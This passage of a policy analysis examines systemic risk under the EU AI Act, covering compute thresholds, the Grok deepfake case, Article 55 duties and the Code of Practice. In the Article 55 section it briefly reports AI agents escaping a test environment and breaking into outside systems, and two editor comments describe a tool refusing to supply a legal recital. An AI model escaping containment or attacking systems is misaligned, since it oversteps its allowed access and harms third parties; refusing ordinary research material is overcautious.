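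None of these depends on how advanced a model is. Hacker and colleagues therefore argue that less advanced models can also create systemic risks if they cause serious harm that can spread widely. Their examples are older image models that people use to make fake nude pictures, and ageing AI in banks that keeps failing because of accumulated technical faults.

The dimensions explain more clearly than the Act's definition why systemic risks matter, but they don't provide a threshold either. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a serious harm to an individual that may not be systemic if such cases remain rare. In their view, such errors become systemic when there are enough of them to damage public trust in information, but they don't specify how many that is.

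The dimensions also exclude little. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. The electricity for one chatbot answer causes tiny emissions, but billions of answers add to climate change, which affects everyone and lasts for centuries. By that reasoning, driving to work also contributes to a systemic risk. This may well be true, but it supports the view that almost any activity does so if enough people take part.

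The academic literature covers an even wider range of risks. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 of 1,781 documents, sorted the risks they found into 13 categories and identified 50 sources of those risks. The categories include loss of control over AI, warfare, discrimination and environmental harm, as well as the concentration of power, harm to animals, AI that can suffer, and the difficulty of governing AI.

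The taxonomy is broad partly because of its method. Uuk and colleagues searched for "systemic risk", but also for terms such as "existential risk", "societal harm" and "societal impact", so they were bound to find risks that the literature on systemic risk in the strict sense doesn't discuss. They also recorded the risks they found without judging whether those risks were plausible. They adopt the Act's definition but read it as meaning large-scale risks to society, which omits the condition that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence of how broadly the term can be used, but weak evidence that all 13 categories meet the definition in Article 3(65).

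### A thousand firms and one model

The best reply to the argument from degrees is that some failures happen together and others don't, which is a difference in structure as well as size. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI tool to keep their accounts, and each firm's tool has a 1 percent chance of failing per year.

If every firm has a different tool and the failures are independent, about 10 firms are affected in an average year. The standard deviation is about 3, so in most years between 7 and 13 firms are affected, and a year with 100 failures will practically never happen.

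If all the firms use one shared model that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the average is still 10. But in 99 years out of 100 no firm fails, and in the other all 1,000 do. The standard deviation is about 100.

The difference affects how firms can prepare. Suppose each failure costs 100,000 euros and the firms keep a joint fund of 2 million euros, enough for 20 failures. With separate tools, the fund runs out in fewer than 2 years in 1,000, and the shortfall is then usually a few hundred thousand euros at most. With the shared model, the fund is short by 98 million euros once a century on average. Insurance works when the many who are unaffected can pay for the few who are affected, so it suits the conventional risks that Renn and colleagues describe.

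Simultaneous failures can also increase the average harm. If outside accountants can rescue 50 firms at a time and each firm has a separate tool, practically every firm whose tool fails gets help. When a shared model fails, 950 firms get none. Averaged over many years, 9.5 firms a year go without help with the shared model, compared with practically zero with separate tools. This is a simple case of collective harm, because each firm's loss depends on how many others fail at the same time.

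No firm could discover any of this from its own figures, because each faces a 1 percent chance of the same loss whether or not it shares a model with the others. *Systemic risks, the Sendai Framework and the 2030 Agenda*, from the UN's disaster risk agency (UNDRR), likewise warns that nobody can measure systemic risk by quantifying its parts separately. Its example is the 2011 flooding around Bangkok, which stopped factories in Japan because they depended on components made in Thailand. A Japanese manufacturer that assessed only the flood risk at its own factory would have missed this risk.

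The general formula of probability and severity still works when applied to the right harm. A 1 percent chance that 1,000 firms fail at once is a risk under Article 3(2). But seeing that risk requires looking at all the firms together, which the provider of the shared model is better placed to do than any of its customers. This is a strong reason to give that provider duties of its own.

### Dependence also comes in degrees

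The reply shows that shared failures need different treatment, but it doesn't sharply separate systemic risks from other risks, because most markets are somewhere between one shared model and a thousand separate tools. The table assumes that each model has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, and that its failure affects all its users.

| Number of models | Firms using each | Average failures per year | Standard deviation | Chance that at least 100 firms fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
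|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 3.1 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | less than 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 31.5 | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 1% |

The standard deviation rises steadily as more firms share a model, with no point at which an ordinary risk suddenly becomes systemic. Which market is more dangerous also depends on how many simultaneous failures count as "at scale", a threshold that someone has to choose because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If the threshold is 100 failures, a market with ten models is more dangerous than a market with one, because a failure on that scale is nearly ten times as likely, but if it is 500, the market with one model is far more dangerous.

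One could perhaps draw the line at complete independence and call every risk with any shared cause systemic. The mathematics gives this some support. With completely independent tools, the outcome becomes more predictable as the market grows. The standard deviation is about 31 percent of the average for 1,000 firms and about 3 percent for 100,000. With a single shared model, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average however many firms there are.

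But complete independence hardly exists. Separate accounting tools may run on the same cloud service or have similar training data. Hacker and colleagues treat linked failures of several models as one type of systemic risk, and the failure of a single widely used model as another. If a risk were non-systemic only when failures were completely independent, almost every risk would therefore be systemic, as the argument from degrees claimed.

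The calculation also covers only sudden failures. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. For example, people could slowly stop trusting photographs without a thousand things failing on the same day.

### Graver content, smaller audience

One way to work with degrees is to let a high value on one scale make up for a low value on another. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), the independently written study of Russian disinformation mentioned earlier, does this for online platforms. The graver the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to count as systemic. The study starts from the observation that a single harmful post is not a systemic risk, since a large platform will always contain some harmful posts.

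The assessment has two stages. Researchers first judge the content, using five questions adapted from a UN plan on incitement to hatred, about the context, the speaker's position and intent, the content and form of the statement, the audience, and how likely or imminent the harm is. They then measure the audience, its exposure and engagement, and how far the platform's algorithms promote the content. The researchers applied this to openly Kremlin-backed accounts and counted at least 165 million subscribers across the major platforms and 16 billion views in less than a year. They concluded that the war propaganda of Russian state media was well within the range of systemic risk.

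A simple version of the rule would multiply a severity score by the number of people who see the content. Suppose the scores run from 1 to 1,000 and a risk is systemic once the result reaches 1 million. Content with a score of 1 would then pose a systemic risk once 1 million people see it, and content with a score of 1,000 once 1,000 people see it. With a threshold of 10 million, both audiences would have to be ten times larger.

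The study contains no such scores or threshold. It acknowledges that its method can't measure risk absolutely, and proposes that researchers build up a body of cases to compare new ones with. This is sensible, because courts often clarify vague standards this way, although assessors of early cases will have few precedents. The method considers the audience in both stages, so a careless assessor could count it twice.

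A flexible test gives power to whoever applies it. Tech Policy Press' *The European Commission’s Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning* objects that the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, is not an independent regulator, so politics may influence what it considers systemic. This is a serious concern for political speech, because people often disagree about how grave a statement is. The Commission has said the study is only one of many sources it can consider.

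The rule is also difficult to apply to AI models because, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes, the public can't see a model's output directly the way it can see posts on a platform. Usually only the person who asked the question reads the answer. This changes when a platform builds a model into its service and publishes the results, as X did with Grok.

### The images that Grok produced

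X, Elon Musk's social network, let users call on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, in public posts. On 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, users began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that Grok created and published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

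The case gives some support to the argument from degrees. One fake nude image is a grave harm to the person in it, but most people would call the risk of it ordinary. With 1.8 million images, the risk is plainly systemic, yet no single image turned it from ordinary to systemic. The severity-and-audience rule handles this fairly well. Images of children are so severe that a small audience would be enough to make the risk systemic, while pictures of adults in bikinis would need to be far more numerous or more widely seen.

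But how the images were made and spread mattered as well as their number. They had a common cause, because one company gave all its users the same poorly protected feature at the same time. Users could see and imitate what others had requested, and the platform could spread the results. Hacker and colleagues call the case a "nearly perfect example" of the risks that arise when a company integrates a model into a platform. If people had made the same number of images with thousands of unconnected programs, and nobody else had seen them, it would still have been a terrible wrong, but no single company could have prevented most of it.

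According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the European Commission responded in January 2026 by opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated what it called systemic risks from Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

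The Commission didn't have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, because the Digital Services Act has no such condition. That could have been hard to show under the AI Act, since older image models can also produce fake nudes. The same images could therefore be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act but not under the AI Act.

The largest failure in this case was that X left Grok out of its risk assessments, so it would have missed the danger under any definition of "systemic". Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published on its systemic risks assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely related to it.

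This omission could also weaken the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues point to Recital 118, which suggests that when a model is built into a very large platform, the company should be presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties because the Digital Services Act already requires risk management there. The presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. But if the platform's assessment ignores the model, the company could be presumed to meet those duties even though nobody has done the risk management that justifies the presumption.

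### A ban that does not mention systemic risk

Legislators also responded with a new AI Act prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) explains that it adds two points to the list of banned practices in Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

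The ban doesn't depend on whether the risk is systemic. It applies to a website with 50 users and to a chatbot with millions, whether the provider's model is old or new. Legislators had good reason to avoid disputes about scale for a harm this grave.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps still involves questions of degree, however. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may still sell systems with adequate technical safeguards, such as tools to detect abuse. No safeguard stops every attempt, so regulators will have to decide how many failures are too many. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

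Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. The criticism is fair for X, which was already subject to that law. It is less convincing for small "nudification" websites, which have far fewer than the 45 million monthly users at which that law's systemic-risk rules begin to apply. These sites are also hard to remove one at a time. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular ones were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began.

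Each app may have few users, but many of them depend on the same few companies to reach the public. On the same day, the Commission therefore also used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such apps, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

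### Choosing where to draw the line

The argument from degrees is right that there is no natural boundary between systemic and ordinary risk. Every proposed test, from Renn's traits to the sharing of a model, is a matter of degree. But that doesn't mean the two ends of the scale are alike, or that the law can't treat them differently. A platform with 44 million users in the EU is hardly safer than one with 45 million, but both are very different from a forum with 200.

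The law often needs a cut-off because a duty either applies to a company or doesn't. Even Luhmann, in a passage that Carey quotes in a footnote, accepted that "technically informed arbitrariness" is not the worst solution when the law has to rely on vague formulas. Carey thinks general-purpose AI needs regulation and objects only to this way of regulating it. A graduated system, in which duties increase with the risk, would make each cut-off matter less, but it would also give companies and regulators more cut-offs to dispute.

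Hacker and colleagues offer a more practical way to justify a cut-off. They would define systemic risk broadly and then decide separately which models should carry the extra duties. Legislators might exempt small companies because the costs would be excessive, or concentrate on the most capable models because regulators have limited staff. They could do either without claiming that the remaining models are incapable of systemic harm.

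A chosen threshold can still be bad if it measures the wrong thing. Carey recounts how the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach because removing the largest fish left a population less likely to produce large fish in future. Any mesh size would have been somewhat arbitrary, but a slightly different one would not have solved the problem.

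The AI Act's line may have a similar weakness, because it depends on how advanced a model is, not on how many people rely on it at once. If the accounting model shared by the thousand firms were old and cheap, its failure would be about as systemic in structure as a failure can be, but would probably fall outside Article 3(65). Bookkeeping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either. The capability test makes more sense for biological weapons, where one user of a very advanced model might cause a disaster.

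## How a model is classified and what follows

<!-- Note for the editor: the research ended before a count of models above 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's list of them, could be looked up, so this section gives no number. The 10,000-user criterion comes from the brief, because the pages showed only criteria (a) to (d) of Annex XIII. This section leaves out what Qureshi and colleagues argue from Recital 110, because a tool had refused the researcher that recital and said not to look for it elsewhere. -->

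Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The company then has extra duties, even if nobody has measured how systemic the risk is.

Article 51 refers to benchmarks and other technical tools for judging whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but leaves the details to the Commission. As a shortcut, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

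### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
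| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. As the last two rows show, a smaller model can use as much computation if it trains on more data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission uses it anyway because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can easily estimate. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

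The count of training operations is cumulative. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything the provider does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle. If pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the provider later uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to teach the model to solve problems step by step, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold even if the provider calls the improved version a new model.

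The guidelines also use a lower figure to indicate which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and a model below 10²³ can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

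According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Most companies that adapt a model for their own customers will use far less.

### Two weeks to notify

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total amount needed for training before pre-training begins. A company that decides in January to train a model with 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations should notify the Commission within two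 weeks, even if training will last until the summer.

Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the computation used to train a model, while the duties to manage risk depend on its capabilities. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations that performed as well as the best models would have high-impact capabilities, so its provider would have the extra duties. But the provider wouldn't have to notify the Commission, which might learn of the model only from benchmark results or a tip.

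With its notification, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. The simplest argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument should be easier to make for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. Because the model is compared with the best models at the time of notification, the argument should also get easier each year for new models trained with the same amount of compute.

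A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as support for this argument, because it counts them as part of the mitigation that the provider is required to carry out.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

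Article 52 offers less to a provider whose model falls behind later. The provider has to submit its arguments with the notification, and it can request a reassessment only if the Commission designated the model. A model that was among the best in 2025 and is mediocre by 2028 may therefore have no clear way out of the category. Hacker and colleagues worry that old models will escape the rules whenever better ones are released. The lack of a clear way out makes that worry less pressing in practice, but it fits badly with the Commission's view that "most advanced" is not a fixed level.

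### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used for training, and the model's types of input and output. Carey also mentions autonomy.

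Another criterion is reach. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission weighs this along with other criteria, so reaching that number doesn't automatically classify the model.

Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities, but Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a mediocre accounting model only because thousands of firms used it, the provider could reply that the model had no risk of the kind that Article 55 requires it to manage.

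A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider should have notified the Commission about it and didn't. In that case, the duties apply from the time the model met the condition.

### Whether the threshold will change

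The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the AI Omnibus changes. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, without a new act of Parliament and the Council, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Hacker and colleagues say the threshold is already under scrutiny for revision.

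They also note that many language models on the market would count as having systemic risk by this measure. The Commission has to publish a list of models classified as having systemic risk and keep it up to date, though it may protect trade secrets.

It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But developers are also training ever larger models, so the current threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the most advanced. Since one number can't correct both problems, the best approach is probably a higher threshold, with better benchmarks for efficient models below it. Article 51 lets the Commission both change the threshold and add benchmarks.

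### Is it enough to be among the most advanced?

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the article covers all of the most advanced models, even if no one can identify such a risk.

Hacker and colleagues reject this reading. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the law would put a model in the category even if it couldn't cause systemic harm, for example because it had near-perfect guardrails.

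The example is a poor one because the Commission's guidelines exclude arguments based on safeguards, and Hacker and colleagues themselves want to ignore safeguards when comparing the risks of different models. Article 52 supports their conclusion better. It lets a provider show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities, which would be pointless if those capabilities alone established systemic risk.

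The two readings can largely be reconciled as a rule about the burden of proof. A model with high-impact capabilities is in the category by default, but the provider can get it out by showing that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission applies the Act this way, describing such models as typically presenting systemic risks and accepting that there may be exceptions. It therefore doesn't need to prove a systemic risk first, whereas it might have to under a strict version of Hacker and colleagues' view.

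Few providers are likely to succeed with this defence. A developer might succeed if it removed nearly all biology and computer security from its training data, so that the model never learned the dangerous skills. The Commission might call this a safeguard, which wouldn't count. But the guidelines also list data curation among the facts relevant to a model's capabilities, and a model that lacks a skill differs from one that refuses to use it. Even then, the provider would have to address every other systemic risk, including manipulation and loss of control.

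### Separating the concept from the list of models

Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk broadly and deciding separately which models to cover. This would settle the dispute. The provision on covered models could use training computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size.

Under the current Act, a regulator who wants to exempt a small company's older model from the rules has to treat its risks as not systemic. Under the proposal, the regulator could acknowledge the risk and state the real reason for the exemption, and people could debate that reason.

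The proposal would be politically difficult, because a law that openly recognised a systemic risk but required nobody to manage it would be hard to defend after an accident. But the same gap already exists, and the definition makes it hard to see, so exposing it is also an argument for the proposal.

Carey considers the either-or classification of models a departure from the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk. The provider of a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations may have none of the extra duties, while the provider of one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ has all of them. The guidelines soften this a little by calling for measures proportionate to the systemic risks, so a provider just above the threshold may have less to do than the developer of the leading model.

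### A protein model outside the rules

A model can also fall outside the rules because it isn't general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which is useful for developing vaccines and treatments. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, but the company EvolutionaryScale offers the 7-billion and 98-billion versions only through its own servers.

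Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3's abilities with seven steps required for a biological attack, and conclude that the model could make four of them easier. They based this judgement on the model's documentation and did not test it experimentally. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The evidence justifies asking a developer to assess the danger before release, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

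Article 55 would require such an assessment, but it apparently doesn't apply to ESM3. The model can do many things with proteins but nothing else, and it doesn't generate human language, which the Commission expects a general-purpose model to do, according to its guidelines. The guidelines also list models of weather and physical systems as examples outside the category. Annex XIII applies only to models that are already general-purpose, although it mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had thought about biological models.

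The paper probably overstates how close the free version comes to the Commission's criteria. It puts that version's training computation at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times the guidelines' indicator for general-purpose models. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹, roughly a fifteenth of the indicator. Reaching the published figure would take about 165 passes through the data. The version with 98 billion parameters would reach it in two or three passes, so the figure most likely belongs to that version. The free version would then fail the computation test as well as the language test.

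Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it, or revise the guidelines to cover models that are versatile within one field. Legislators could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

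Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. An amendment would take longer but seems sounder. If skill at many protein tasks makes a model general-purpose, skill at many kinds of weather forecasting might too, and the term would lose much of its meaning. No remedy would recover the copies of the free version that people have already downloaded.

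### The duties under Article 55

The four extra duties are to evaluate the model, manage its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The Commission also says that incident reports must reach the AI Office without undue delay and that the security duty covers the model's physical infrastructure.

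Developers of open-source models are normally exempt from some of the basic documentation duties, but not if their model has systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers that don't follow the Code of Practice have to show compliance by other adequate means.

The duty to assess and mitigate risk applies throughout the model's lifecycle, so it covers damage a model does before release. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

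### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page describes informal technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step, with the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

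More detailed rules on evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. They cover how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) both give this date. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and so is well placed to know. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date may come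 from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which appeared on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Those topics concern all general-purpose models, so the number is a poor guide to how many companies have models with systemic risk.

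The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Article 55 is less strict and lets a provider release a model with systemic risk if the provider assesses and mitigates that risk.

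Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider must supply what the European Commission requests, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send such a request when the panel needs information for its own work. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation.

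The maximum fine for a model provider is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros for neglecting its duties under Article 55 or for giving the Commission misleading answers about them.

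## How the Code of Practice identifies systemic risks, and the role of standards

<!-- Note for the editor: no page covered ISO and IEC work on general-purpose models, or whether the Commission has requested standards for these models since its request of June 2025, so both points are still open. The account of Articles 40 and 56 rests on the brief and on the Code's references to them. The objections of Carey and Palumbo come from the brief and earlier sections. This section leaves out what critics argue from Recital 110, because a tool had refused the researcher that recital and said not to look for it elsewhere. -->

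Article 55 doesn't list the systemic risks that providers must assess and mitigate. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting its Safety and Security chapter. One of them reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025 on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

Every provider's list of systemic risks must include four "specified" risks. The provider adds any other risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, using the procedure in Measure 2.1 and the criteria in Appendix 1.

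### Four risks on every list

The four specified risks are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to cause attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

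The Code treats these four risks as systemic in every case, so a provider that follows it can't leave out chemical weapons on the ground that older models give similar help. Putting a risk on the list doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, because the provider still has to analyse the risk and may find that it is low.

The Code defines the weapons and cyber risks to include "significantly" lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the harm they can do. This implies a comparison, but the Code doesn't specify whether the baseline is older models, a search engine or no help at all. Its definition of loss of control contains no comparison.

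### The test for any other risk

Appendix 1 begins with five types of risk, one for each interest listed in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples that providers must draw on, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

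The appendix then turns three conditions of Article 3(65) into "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it affects the Union market, and it can spread along the value chain.

The table applies the six "contributing characteristics" to the earlier example of an advanced model, used by many recruitment programs, that ranks applicants over fifty below equally qualified younger ones.

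| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Biased ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on capability | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or emerges only in the most advanced models | Unclear, because research on bias and model size is mixed |
| Dependence on reach | The risk grows as more people use the model | Yes |
| High velocity | Harm can happen faster than anyone can respond | Partly: one update can change rankings at many firms overnight, but most of the harm builds up over months |
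| Compounding or cascading effects | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Partly: a long spell without work can count against an applicant next time |
| Difficulty of reversal | Repair takes extraordinary effort or is impossible | Partly: firms can correct a ranking but can't give back lost years of work |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes: one developer's mistake affects many employers |

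The Code doesn't weight these characteristics or set a minimum number of them. As their name suggests, they can support a finding that a risk is systemic but can't replace a missing essential characteristic.

The two lists also help interpret the word "specific". Dependence on capability is only a contributing characteristic, so a risk that grows slightly with capability is presumably not yet specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code lists dependence on reach separately, which weakens Hacker and colleagues' argument that discrimination is systemic partly because people use the most advanced models more widely. Under the Code, wide use can make a risk more serious, but it doesn't seem enough to make the risk specific to those models' capabilities.

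### Large-scale discrimination under Measure 2.1

Suppose the developer of the model in the table has signed the Code and has to decide whether discrimination in hiring is a systemic risk.

The developer first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It must consider general evidence, such as published research, and information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel. Discrimination belongs on this list because the Code names it as an example and researchers have studied bias in language models extensively.

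The developer then analyses the nature of each risk, as in the table, and its sources. The Code lists possible sources, including discriminatory bias, the number of business users and end-users, the level of human oversight and a lack of explainability. The developer might find that the bias comes from its training data, and that the harm is greater where employers let the model reject people without review.

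Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is systemic. The decision depends mainly on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the hardest condition for this risk to meet. If the new model only ranks written applications, and does so with less bias than an earlier model, the risk probably doesn't meet that condition. But if the new model can also conduct job interviews, which the earlier model could not do, and wrongly marks down 9 percent of older applicants in them, the developer will find it much harder to conclude that the risk is not systemic.

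The result can therefore depend on how the developer describes the risk. "Discrimination in automated interviews" may be new, but it is also a form of "discrimination in hiring", which existed long before the most advanced models. The Code doesn't specify how broadly to define a risk, so a developer that wants to avoid further work can choose the broader description.

If the developer concludes that the risk is systemic, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The general definition of risk in Article 3(2) combines the same two elements. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position in a risk matrix, or a percentage and a sum in euros.

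The developer also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For discrimination, if tiers are unsuitable, it may use other criteria, such as a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of older and younger applicants. In both cases it must add a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they are expected to go through it for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

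If the developer concludes that the risk is not systemic, these later steps don't apply to it. This is a weakness, because the Code's main rules on testing come after the identification of risks. Measure 2.1 requires the developer to consider relevant information about the model, including test results it already has, but doesn't clearly require new tests. A developer could therefore dismiss the risk of discrimination without ever measuring it.

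### From six risks to four

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the six compulsory risks in the first draft of the Code. Four are still compulsory, with slightly different wording. The other two were the automated use of models for AI research and large-scale discrimination.

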